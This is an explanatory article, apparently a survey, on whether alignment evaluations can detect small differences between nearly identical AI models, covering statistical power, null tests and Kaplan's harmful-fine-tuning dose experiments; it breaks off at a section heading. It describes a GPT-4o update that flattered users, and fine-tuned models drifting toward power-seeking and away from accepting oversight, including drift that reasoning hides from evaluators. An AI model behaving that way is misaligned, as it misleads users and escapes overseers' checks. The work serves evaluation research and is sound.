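# Testing whether alignment evaluations can tell nearly identical targets apart

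## What it means for an evaluation to tell two targets apart

An alignment evaluation scores an AI system's behavior against some standard of how the system ought to behave. The standard may be a company's written rules for its model, or the opinions of a group of people. Developers run these tests largely to compare a new version of a model with the old one, or their own model with a competitor's. Almost any test will show a large difference between two systems. Nearly identical systems are harder to tell apart, because matching scores can mean that the systems behave the same way or that the test was too coarse to detect the difference.

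OpenAI ran into this in April 2025. Over two days it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that it expected users to find fairly subtle. Three days after the release began, it was already making corrections, and on 28 April it started a full rollback. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

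OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests that the update passed before launch. Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety evaluations mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model, and the model's answers on subjects such as suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of real users and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and their usage. Expert testers also talked to the model. The offline results generally looked good, and the A/B users seemed to like the update. Some of the experts said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update.

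OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, but none of the tests that could have delayed the launch measured it. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler concluded that the company had not run the right tests, then asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown. Such a test would have helped only if it could detect a shift as small as the one that occurred. OpenAI also reported that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually but together may have made the model sycophantic. A coarse test is least useful in that situation, because it can pass each of several small changes even when nobody would accept their combined effect.

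### Terms, and three properties that are easy to confuse

The *target* is whatever an evaluation is meant to identify or score, here one version of GPT-4o. An *item* is a single question or scenario with the rule for scoring the answer, and the *scorer* is the program, model or person that applies the rule. *Resolution* is the smallest difference between two targets that the evaluation detects reliably. To measure it, a tester needs a *minimal contrast*, a pair of targets that differ only in one small, known way.

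The term "resolution" comes from measurement science. JCGM's *4.14 resolution*, an entry in the field's international vocabulary, defines it as the smallest change in a quantity that produces a perceptible change in the reading. The entry adds that resolution can depend on noise and on the value of the quantity itself. Both points also apply to AI evaluations. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 separate questions. If one flatters the user 1% of the time and the other 4%, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the rates are 50% and 53%, the same three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

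Noise also sets a *noise floor*, the size of the differences an evaluation shows when nothing relevant has changed. Anthropic encountered one in early 2026, when users complained that its coding tool, Claude Code, had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback, but the company eventually traced them to three separate changes. One was an instruction to keep answers short, added to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss from that line. When Anthropic later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. This case involved coding quality rather than alignment, but the pattern is close to OpenAI's. The earlier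 tests may have lacked the right items or had too few of them, and either fault would have produced the same result.

Resolution differs from *reliability*, which means getting the same reading twice from the same target, and from *validity*, which means measuring what one set out to measure. OpenAI's tests roughly illustrate each.

A fixed set of mathematics problems is reliable, in that running it twice on the same model should give nearly the same score. But it is not a valid test of flattery, and adding more problems would not help it distinguish a flattering model from an honest one.

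An A/B test can have resolution even if its individual ratings are inconsistent and don't measure alignment. One person's thumbs-up poorly predicts even that person's next rating, but with enough people the average will reveal a small shift in approval. However, the test measures only approval, and users can approve of being flattered. OpenAI came to a similar view of its own training, in which it had added thumbs ratings as an extra reward, and said that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

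The expert testers came closest to validity, because some sensed a real problem in the model's behaviour. But others were more concerned with its tone and style, there was no score to compare with the previous version, and a different group might well have formed a different impression.

Resolution depends partly on reliability. An evaluation whose total score moves by five points from one run to the next cannot resolve a two-point difference, so the total must be somewhat reliable, even if individual answers are not. Resolution does not require validity, because an evaluation can detect very small differences in the wrong property.

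### False alarms, misses and power

A *false alarm* is a reported difference between targets that do not differ, and a *miss* is a failure to report a difference that exists. Testers control false alarms directly by choosing a *significance level*, the false-alarm rate they will accept, conventionally 5%. At that level, someone who compares a model with itself twenty times should expect about one "significant" difference. Readers who look only at the scores will raise many more false alarms. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns that on a benchmark of a few thousand items, a two-point gap between models is often within the noise.

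Misses are harder to control, because their rate depends on how large the true difference is. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. The usual goal is 80%, which still means missing one in five real differences of that size. Reversing the calculation gives the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference that the test would detect with the stated power. Basile, Sarvazyan and González (2026) write in *How Many Samples Do We Need?* that many evaluations of language software have too little power, which leads to overstated claims of improvement. This happens because, when a test has low power, a small true effect passes the threshold only when chance makes it look larger.

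*Capable but Careless* (2026) tested whether AI agents that operate a computer leak private information. With 117 test cases, it could detect differences in leakage rate as small as 11.7 percentage points at 80% power, or 14.8 points at 95%. A smaller part of the study, with 50 cases, could detect only differences of at least 17.2 points at 80% power. That was ample for the study's purpose, since one of its main comparisons was between rates of 14% and 98%, but it would be poorly suited to comparing a model with its next minor revision.

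Sycophancy research has the same problem. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) examined models running in software that lets them act as agents. Pooled over six models, the measured difference was 12.8 points, and statistical power was above 99%. For single models, with 200 answers on each side, power ranged from 42% to 80%. At 42% power, a test is more likely to miss the effect than to find it, so a nonsignificant result would be weak evidence that the model's behavior had not changed.

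A result of "no significant difference" should be reported with its minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference the test could reliably have caught. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), which studies how the stored memories of AI assistants drift when a different model takes over, reports one comparison with a difference of 0.009 and a minimum detectable effect of about 0.033. The paper concludes that it cannot distinguish no effect from one too small to detect, and that settling the question would take ten to fifteen times as much data.

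A test can detect effects smaller than its minimum detectable effect, but less reliably. Under the usual settings, it has an even chance of detecting an effect about seven tenths as large, and misses outnumber detections only below that point. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about long videos, therefore slightly overstates the problem when it describes all effects below the minimum as "more often missed than found".

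The same audit also shows that the minimum detectable effect depends on which systems are compared as well as on the number of items, which matters more for close targets. When two systems answer the same questions and seldom disagree, the difference between their scores is less noisy, so a smaller effect can be detected. With 200 questions, the smallest differences the audit could detect between methods of choosing video frames were 8.3 to 10.4 points, although researchers had reported gains of between 1 and 5 points for such methods. Another kind of change altered the correctness of only 2.5% to 7.5% of the answers, and there the same number of questions could detect smaller differences. Nearly identical targets will often resemble this second case. Their differences are small, but they also disagree rarely, so it takes a sample-size calculation to tell whether an evaluation can detect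 those differences.

### Where the design comes from

Other fields have long tested their instruments on small, known differences. Clinical chemists, for example, test how little of a drug or hormone an assay can detect. In the procedure described in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation* (Armbruster and Pry, 2008), the laboratory first measures samples containing none of the substance and sets a limit that 95% of those blank readings stay under. It then measures samples containing a small known amount and finds the concentration at which 95% of readings exceed the limit. An older shortcut used blanks alone, and Armbruster and Pry quote the complaint that it "defines only the ability to measure nothing". JCGM's *4.18 detection limit* defines the limit by the probabilities of two errors, reporting a substance that is absent and missing one that is present, and gives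 5% as the recommended default for each. This is stricter on misses than the 80% power customary in AI, which allows a 20% miss rate. An evaluation likewise needs both a *null test*, which compares a target with itself, and a test on a pair with a real difference of known size.

Software engineers took a similar approach with mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s. They insert small faults into a working program, one at a time, and count how many the program's tests catch. *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to language models that act as scorers, checking software design diagrams against written descriptions. Across 547 faulty diagrams, six scorer set-ups caught 82.4% of the faults overall. The rate varied from 62.3% for a deleted attribute to 97.8% for an attribute from an unrelated domain, so an average over easy faults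 would have overstated the scorers' ability. One of the models, GPT-5 mini, caught 86.6%, almost the best result. Yet when it reviewed diagrams without inserted faults, human reviewers upheld only 35.5% of the problems it reported. A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a scorer that flags everything will catch most faults.

The word "minimal" comes from linguistics. "Pat" and "bat" differ in one sound and mean different things, which shows that English speakers use that sound difference to carry meaning. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) contains 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs built on this principle, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and tests whether language models give the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Some of the generated sentences were implausible, but this didn't affect the comparison because both sentences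 in a pair were equally implausible. Holding everything else constant lets a tester attribute a difference to its cause.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, applied the idea to ordinary test questions by slightly editing items from ten existing datasets, usually so that the right answer changed. On one reading test, a model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, while the researchers' own scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the four datasets where they tested themselves. Gardner and colleagues note that failing such a set shows a model has not grasped the distinction, but passing cannot confirm that it has, since nobody can write every nearby question. Similarly, separating one close pair of targets does not confirm that an evaluation can separate other pairs.

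Researchers vary the questions when they use linguistic pairs and contrast sets to test a model. To test an evaluation, a tester instead keeps the questions fixed and varies the target. Mutation testing is the most similar method.

### Models, specifications and populations

In practice, nearly identical targets are of three kinds. The most familiar is *modified models*, such as a model before and after an update, a change of prompt or some extra training. Compression, which shrinks a model to make it cheaper to run, also produces a near-copy, and developers usually want to claim that it has changed nothing important. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) sets out a rule for auditing such claims. The audit calculates how many items a test would need to show that the two models' accuracies are within two percentage points of each other, or within the claim's own margin if there is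 one. If the original test had fewer items, the audit labels the claim "underpowered for its own assertion". A claim can receive this label even when the compressed model really is as good as the original.

A *specification* is a written statement of how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which discourages sycophancy. If a company rewrites one sentence of its specification, such as one about when a model should volunteer criticism, the two versions are close targets even though no model has changed. A tester can give the same answers to two scorers, one using the old text and one using the new, and compare their scores. Most answers will have nothing to do with the rewritten sentence, so a general set of test items may show no difference.

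A developer who wants a model to reflect one group's views needs a test that can tell that group from *similar populations*. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) simulated survey respondents by having language models answer as a described person, and changed one attribute of the description at a time. Changing education moved the answers by 0.59 standard deviations, and changing gender by 0.12. With 100 paired comparisons, the smallest detectable shift was 0.28 for a single test and 0.50 after correction for the many tests run together. The study could therefore detect the effect of education but lacked the power to establish that of gender, and it treats the gender result as indicating only direction.

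## Building two models that differ by a known amount

Testers have to build a minimal contrast themselves, because nobody knows beforehand how much two versions of a commercial model differ. They usually use *fine-tuning*, a short round of extra training on a finished model. They pick one type of content, such as bad medical advice, and train copies of a model on data that contain different shares of it, called *doses*.

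The tester controls the dose exactly but has to measure its effect, which may differ from one setting to another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used two methods that make models cheaper to run as known differences, because Kaplan had already found that they lowered answer quality by 0.59 and 1.05 points on a seven-point scale. In the new study both lowered it by about twice as much, which he attributes to a different way of choosing words and to harder problems. A dose series therefore gives an evaluation's resolution as an amount of the ingredient. For example, a test might detect a model trained on data that are half harmful but miss one trained on data that are a quarter harmful.

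Bad advice is useful training data because models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad data, such as computer code with security holes, sometimes start to misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) gave two fine-tuned copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 the opening "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun. A tester can therefore train a model on one subject and test it on another, so that the test does more than repeat the training data.

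### The arms and what they rule out

An *arm* is one model together with the settings it runs under. Besides the altered model, the experiment needs a *matched control*, a copy that gets the same amount and kind of training without the ingredient being tested. Without this control, a tester may blame the ingredient for a change that any fine-tuning would have caused, or may underestimate the ingredient's effect. In Schreiber and Goldstein's results for GPT-4o, the size of the effect depends heavily on which model is the reference. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common false beliefs, the unmodified model scored 75.5%, the copy trained on insecure code 63.5%, and the copy trained on secure code 83.0%. The insecure-code copy therefore scored 12 points below the original model but 19.5 points below the control.

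The null test keeps testers from mistaking ordinary variation for a difference between models. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the tester samples each model twice on the same items and compares the two sets of answers. Because both sets come from the same model, the expected difference between their scores is zero, however biased the scorer is. The spread of the observed differences around zero is the noise floor. Passing this test does not show that the scorer is right, since a bias that affects both samples equally cancels out.

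It also doesn't catch every software fault, so Kaplan added another null comparison in his study of cost-cutting methods. In *speculative decoding*, a small model proposes words and the full model accepts or rejects them by a rule that leaves the full model's word probabilities unchanged, apart from rounding. Any larger difference from the full model's ordinary output must therefore come from a programming error. During development, this comparison exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

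Training also involves chance. A *seed* is a number that fixes the random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. Repeating the training with a second seed reduces the risk of attributing a chance result to the ingredient. An evaluation that can detect wholly harmful training data may not detect a mixture, so it also helps to train models with a series of doses.

Finally, the tester needs to check that training produced the intended change, because an evaluation cannot be faulted for missing a change that isn't there. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. In one of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, the rate of misaligned behaviour barely changed, from 13.5% to 13.7%. The researchers confirmed that the training had converged and that the added weights were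 active during the test. But in 48 of the model's 64 layers, their method did not modify the part that carries information from one word to the next, which may have limited the training's effect. A falling training error is weaker evidence of a change than a direct test of whether the model now does what the data taught.

### Kaplan's medical-advice series

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) combined most of these arms. Kaplan used a published set of 6,000 medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly harmful one. He trained the 0% copy of a model only on the correct answers and the 100% copy only on the harmful ones. For the doses in between, he replaced some correct answers with the harmful answers to the same questions. Each larger dose kept all the harmful answers from the smaller ones, so the training data for two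 neighbouring copies differed only in the newly replaced answers.

He trained two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an operator can switch this off. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has no separate reasoning phase. Qwen received ten harmful doses from 1% to 100%, and Llama received three, at 75%, 90% and 100%.

The main test, on self-interest, checked whether a model declines resources, access or autonomy beyond what its task requires. It had 30 question stems, each in six paraphrases. Another 30 stems, also in six paraphrases each, tested whether the model would accept being stopped or modified, and 35 questions from the HarmBench collection, without paraphrases, were requests for help with something harmful. A separate language model, Llama-3.3-70B, sorted the replies into categories, one of which counted as aligned. *Drift* was the change in the percentage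 of aligned replies relative to the 0% copy. Every comparison was a *paired comparison*, in which both models answered the same questions and Kaplan calculated the difference for each question.

He counted stems, rather than paraphrases, as independent evidence. A model that grabs resources in one wording of a stem is likely to do so in another, so treating paraphrases as independent would have understated the variance of some comparisons by a factor of three.

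The subjects were chosen from a preliminary run on seven aspects of alignment. The 100% copy's score on self-interest had fallen by about 18 points, but its overall score had fallen by only 2.6, which was within the noise, so the average alone would have hidden the change. Picking the aspect with the largest fall tends to exaggerate the fall, so Kaplan wrote new stems before running the main experiments. The fall on the new stems was 12 points.

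### How precise the measurement was

Kaplan ran a null test that compared two samples of the same model in each of 40 arms. On self-interest, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two arms, the number expected by chance. It excluded zero in one arm on accepting oversight and in none on harmful requests. The two samples typically differed by about three points on self-interest.

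Most of that noise came from the models. When the scorer labelled 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them, and it accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the main self-interest comparisons. More questions would therefore have improved precision far more than a more consistent scorer. However, the scorer's consistent labels were not always correct. On the medical questions that Kaplan used to check the training, it labelled only 77% of the answers known to be harmful as harmful, so the study's rates of harmful advice are too low.

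The minimum detectable effect, which Kaplan set at 2.8 standard errors for 80% power, was about 3 to 11 points for self-interest, depending on the model and its settings. For harmful requests, which had 35 questions and no paraphrases, it was higher, at 11 to 23 points. Kaplan estimates he would have needed 50 to 140 stems instead of 30 to detect a five-point drift in self-interest on the noisier models.

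### The same model with reasoning on and off

With reasoning on, harmful training seemed to have little effect on Qwen until almost all of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same copies got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. The table gives self-interest drift in percentage points, followed by the share of held-out medical questions that drew a harmful answer.

| Harmful share of training data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
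|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, Qwen with reasoning on | 0 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Drift, Qwen with reasoning off | 0 | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Drift, Llama | 0 | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning off | 0% | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

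At 75% harmful data, the drift with the same weights was about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 points with it off. Anyone who tested this copy only in its usual configuration, with reasoning on, would have passed it.

Kaplan used the medical questions to check that the training had worked, but they would have misled the same tester. With reasoning on, the 75% copy gave harmful answers to only 2% of them, as if the training had failed. The check has to cover the same range of settings as the evaluation. In another experiment, Kaplan left Qwen's weights unchanged and put 100 harmful medical exchanges before each question, written as if the model had given the answers itself. Self-interest changed by less than a point, and none of the model's answers to the medical questions were harmful. But he ran this experiment only with reasoning on, so the examples may have had no effect, or reasoning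 may have hidden one.

Reasoning also pushed every copy towards the top of the scale. The 0% copy gave the aligned self-interest answer 88% of the time without reasoning and 97% with it. This *ceiling effect* leaves little room to detect a difference between copies. A finer scale did not help, because when another model rated the replies from 1 to 7, 97% of the 0% copy's replies got the top mark.

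The ceiling also makes the evaluation look more sensitive than it is. Scores vary little when nearly all the answers are the same, which is why Kaplan could detect drifts of about 3 points with reasoning on but only drifts of at least 6.5 points with it off. However, a three-point drop near the top of the scale can reflect a much larger change in the model's tendencies than a three-point drop in the middle, so the smallest detectable drifts in the two settings can't be compared directly in percentage points.

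### What a bounded null result covers

A finding of "no detectable drift" is more informative with an *equivalence bound*, the range around zero that probably contains the true difference. Kaplan used the smallest symmetrical range that contains the 90% confidence interval. For the 75% copy with reasoning on, the interval was −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the bound was about ±3. The 25% copy with reasoning off had a measured drift of −4.7 points and a bound of ±9.2. Neither result counts as a detection, but only the first is evidence that the drift is small.

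The bound holds for only one configuration, in which the model reasons before answering. In that configuration, the 75% copy answers these questions almost as the control does, but the 30-point drop without reasoning shows that this is little evidence about the model in general. The bound doesn't apply if an operator shortens or disables reasoning to save money.

Even for that configuration, a bound of 3 points is somewhat optimistic. Kaplan measured most of the doses on different rented servers from the control, and readings of the unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, which the interval doesn't account for. A second copy trained at the same dose with a new seed had a bound of 4.3 points. Kaplan also calculated the bounds after seeing the results, although he had used 5 points as his threshold for "no effect" when planning the experiments. The evidence rules out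 anything close to a 30-point drift with reasoning on, but is weaker support for a drift below 3 points.

### Why reasoning might hide the drift

Kaplan offers three explanations, including the ceiling, which could all be partly true. We can estimate the ceiling's effect from his figures. With reasoning off, the 75% dose raised the share of answers that were not aligned from about 12% to 43%, a fivefold increase in the odds. If the dose had raised the odds by the same factor with reasoning on, starting from 3.4%, the drift would have been about 12 percentage points. The measured drift was about 1 point, so the ceiling accounts for only part of the difference.

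Another possibility is a mismatch between training and testing. The medical examples were plain questions and answers without reasoning. They may have changed how Qwen answers directly but had little effect on how it answers after reasoning, a mode its developer had trained separately. Or the reasoning may allow the model's original safety training to override the newly learned habit.

To separate these accounts, Kaplan varied what came before the answer. In one experiment he cut the model's reasoning off at a fixed length. At the 75% dose, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens (word fragments), even though the reasoning was usually unfinished. Longer limits changed little. In another experiment he replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either repeated dots or one repeated empty sentence. The drift was 23 points with nothing before the answer,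 15 with either filler, and 5 with the model's own reasoning.

The filler results favour the mismatch account, since a row of dots contains no deliberation. The larger effect of real reasoning fits the idea that its content matters. But the benefit of filler over nothing was statistically clear in only one of four comparisons, and Kaplan made those comparisons after looking at the data. He suggests testing this more directly by fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included and checking whether the drift then appears.

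There was little evidence for a more worrying explanation, that the model forms a bad intention in its reasoning and then writes a harmless answer. At the 75% dose, misaligned reasoning preceded an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 cases. This check is coarse because the scorer had been validated on answers, not on reasoning.

Kaplan's handling of unfinished replies may also have hidden some drift. After fine-tuning, Qwen often used all 8,000 tokens it was allowed without answering. The 0% copy did so at least once on 30% of the questions, and the 100% copy on 40%. Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. In the experiment that cut reasoning off instead, a drift of about 4 points remained at the 75% dose even with 4,096 tokens of reasoning. There were signs that the drift was larger when the model reasoned longest.

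Kaplan also compared risky financial advice with prudent advice. Llama drifted by 41 points, while Qwen, with reasoning on, drifted by only 6. The Qwen result was no longer distinguishable from zero once he excluded replies that took no position. The study covers two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, one training-set size and a few kinds of question, all resembling test questions. Larger models may behave differently, and the experiments did not include a model that deliberately hides a change.

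### Internal readings: sensitive but not specific

A tester with access to a model's weights can look for the change inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Using published code, Kaplan found directions in those numbers that separate responses showing a trait, such as power-seeking, from responses that don't. He then measured how far each fine-tuned copy's numbers had moved along those directions. He took these measurements on the question alone, before the model wrote any reasoning or answer.

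On Qwen, the power-seeking reading rose steadily with the share of harmful data. At 75% harmful data, it was 71% of the way from the 0% copy's reading to the 100% copy's, the same fraction as the self-interest drift with reasoning off. The readings therefore showed a change that did not appear in the model's answers when it reasoned.

Training on correct medical advice alone shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as adding harmful answers then did, although it did not make the model's self-interest answers any worse. Comparing the 0% copy with the original model on this reading would therefore have raised a false alarm about harmless training. The reading can be used to detect harm only when the model is compared with a matched control.

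OpenAI researchers had reported an even earlier internal signal. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples with varying shares of bad code or bad health advice. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad data for health and 75% for code. One internal feature, which they linked to toxic characters in fiction and elsewhere, was already more active at 5%, when their behavioural tests still detected no misalignment. Kaplan's power-seeking reading had not moved at 7.5%, so how early an internal measure detects a change depends heavily on which quantity is measured. The OpenAI feature also separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly, but the researchers had picked it from 2.1 million features partly because it had risen in nine of those misaligned models, so some of that success comes from the selection.

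Internal readings also have their own noise floor, and error bars based only on resampling the test prompts, the obvious method, can greatly understate it. When Kaplan resampled the prompts, the readings moved by only 1% to 3% of the full shift. When he retrained with a different seed, some of them moved by about 20%.

### Variation between training runs

Behavioural scores vary between training runs too. Kaplan repeated three of his fine-tunes with a second seed. On self-interest, Qwen's drift with reasoning on was 12.1 and 12.4 points at the 100% dose and 1.2 and 2.3 at the 75% dose. Llama's was 30.6 and 25.3 at 100%. Each pair agreed within its intervals. Llama's five-point gap is small next to a drift of 25 or 30 points, but a gap that size would matter a great deal when comparing doses that lie close together.

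Schreiber and Goldstein used two seeds more widely. They trained open models from 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code and on secure code, then compared the two versions on 240 sentence openings. Of the 12 models, two showed significant emergent misalignment on both seeds and three on one seed only. (One of the remaining seven had results for a single seed.)

The three models whose gap was significant with only one seed still moved in the same direction with both, though the larger gap was between 1.7 and 3 times the smaller. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, had a gap of 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed, which just missed significance (p = 0.051), and 2.06 with the other. When effects were smaller, even the direction could change between seeds. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 0.33 points worse after training on insecure code with one seed and 0.37 points better with the other.

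A smooth dose curve does not show that the dose had an effect if every point on it comes from the same seed. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which describes an entry in an image-evaluation contest, reports that errors on 1,000 test items fell steadily from 49 to 35 as the training set grew from 2,000 to 3,000 examples. With three fresh seeds, the average stayed between 39.7 and 40.7 errors at every size. Two of the models had the same score but disagreed on 17 items.

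Getting rid of this noise can take many training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more between seeds than between any of the training recipes compared. Establishing the largest difference between recipes, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 training runs per recipe, and establishing a difference of 3.2 points would have taken about 40. Yet the share of reasoning written in Greek was 100% on all three seeds. A tester has to measure seed variation for the outcome of interest, because one outcome may be stable across seeds when another is not.

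Domingues and colleagues gave most of their harmful fine-tunes a control trained on the same prompts, with the same settings and seed. Sharing a seed removes some accidental differences between a model and its control, but each still comes from a single training run. The researchers computed their confidence intervals, such as 0.213 to 0.225 for one model's overall shift, by resampling the test items, and they acknowledge that these intervals leave out variation between training runs. The ranking of the eight models is therefore less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

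The number of seeds a tester needs depends on the claim. One copy of each model is enough to show that an evaluation can tell those two finished models apart, because any effect of the seeds is part of the real difference between them. Attributing that difference to the ingredient requires training each model with several seeds, because the sample size for that claim is the number of training runs. Asking the same two copies more questions does not increase it.

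### Variation between servers and software

A model's answers can change with the program that runs it, called an *inference engine*, even when the weights stay the same. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on five widely used engines and a reference program, holding weights, prompts and hardware fixed. The worst case was a small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, which scored 78.5% on school mathematics problems with the reference program and 61.9% with the engine Ollama. On JailbreakBench, which measures how easily hostile prompts get past a model's safeguards, the same model's vulnerability varied by 8.9 points across engines. This variation is larger than the self-interest drift Kaplan measured at any dose up to 75% with reasoning on.

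Much of the largest gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama inserted an extra marker at the start of the prompt and penalised the model for repeating words. Switching off the penalty raised the mathematics score by 11.7 points, and removing the marker, in a separate trial, raised it by 7.4. Users can correct such settings once they know about them. Rounding differences are harder to correct. Engines add numbers in different orders to gain speed, and the tiny discrepancies occasionally change which word the model picks, after which the rest of the answer can differ too. On a 198-question science test, individual optimisations of this kind changed scores by up to 3.5 points. Two models with similar scores on that test swapped ranks when Pape and colleagues switched engines.

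A tester cannot correct for an engine's effect by measuring it once and subtracting it. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of running three small models, with random word choice switched off. The engine vLLM gave practically the same scores as the reference program for a Llama model and a Gemma model. For a Qwen model, it differed significantly on 10 of 11 measures, by an average of 2.5 points across the study's benchmarks. When a comparison uses two different models, a change of engine may therefore affect only one of them.

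Text changes much more often than scores do. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing a single component within one engine altered the generated text on 39% to 55% of prompts. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined whether a model's refusals change when the server processes several requests together, a measure closer to an alignment score. Automatic scoring put the rate of changed safety labels at 0.51%. A manual review of 63 apparent changes found only 17 real ones, which implied a rate of about 0.16%. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the scorer had misread.

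The few label changes depended on the server's arithmetic. Kadadekar reran 55 answers whose labels had changed before. On the standard software, 22 of the labels changed again, but none did on a version designed to give the same result however many requests it handles at once. A label-change rate as low as 0.16% hardly matters for most comparisons, but it could matter for two models that differ only on rare, borderline requests.

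The simplest precaution is to run every arm on the same server with the same software and settings. In *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), a study of fine-tuned software agents, the original models ran in a more heavily compressed form than the fine-tuned one, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of training. Adding test questions would have given a more precise estimate of the combined effect of training and compression, but would not have separated the two.

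Kaplan also included the unmodified model in every session as a precaution, and found that its scores differed between servers. On one later server, its self-interest score was 2.8 points lower than on the first. The gap shrank to 0.3 when he excluded replies that took no position, many of which reflected a misunderstanding of the question. The apparent difference between servers may have come largely from how the scorer handled confused answers.

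## How many items a close comparison needs

Even when two models run on the same server with the same software, chance affects the comparison in two ways. A different set of questions would have given different scores, and so would a different set of replies to the same questions. Adding items reduces both effects, and before running the evaluation, a tester can calculate how many are enough.

### From item differences to a sample size

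Suppose two models answer the same *n* items, and each reply scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. On each item, the tester subtracts the second model's score from the first's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. The average of these differences is the gap between the two pass rates.

The precision of that average depends on how much the item differences vary. Their variance, *s*², is the variance of the first model's scores plus the variance of the second's, minus twice the covariance, which measures how much the two models tend to pass and fail the same items. The same items tend to be hard for different models, so the covariance is usually positive. Subtracting it makes the comparison more precise than if the models had answered different items, because the covariance would then be zero.

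The *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error in the average, is *s*/√*n*. A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. But the measured gap scatters around the true one. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all repetitions would fall short of the threshold. For 80% of them to clear it, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. With *d* for the gap, this gives two formulas:

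minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × *s* / √*n*

items needed to detect a gap of *d* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example in which two models pass 65% and 60% of the items and their scores have a correlation of 0.30. The variance of pass-or-fail scores is *p*(1 − *p*), so the two variances are 0.2275 and 0.24. The covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations, or 0.070. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum of the variances gives *s*² = 0.327, so *s* = 0.572, and detecting the five-point gap takes 1,028 items. If the models answered separate sets of items, each would need about 1,470.

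Kotawala also describes a tempting shortcut that gives too low a number, 515 items. It takes the 736 items given by a textbook formula for unpaired data and multiplies by one minus the correlation, or 0.7. But 736 allows for chance error in only one of the two scores. Allowing for both doubles it to 1,471, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives 1,030, almost the right answer. With only 515 items, a tester would detect the five-point gap about half the time.

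Because the formula squares the gap, halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed. Chance errors partly cancel as items are added, but so slowly that four times as many items only halve the standard error. With the same variance, detecting a gap of 2.5 points takes about 4,100 items, and detecting a gap of one point takes about 26,000.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, already warned that significant results from small samples would exaggerate the true effect or even reverse it. In the example above, if the true gap were one point and the tester ran 1,028 items, the difference would be statistically significant only about 9% of the time. Every significant result would show a gap of 3.5 points or more, and about one in fifteen would favour the wrong model.

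### Counting disagreements

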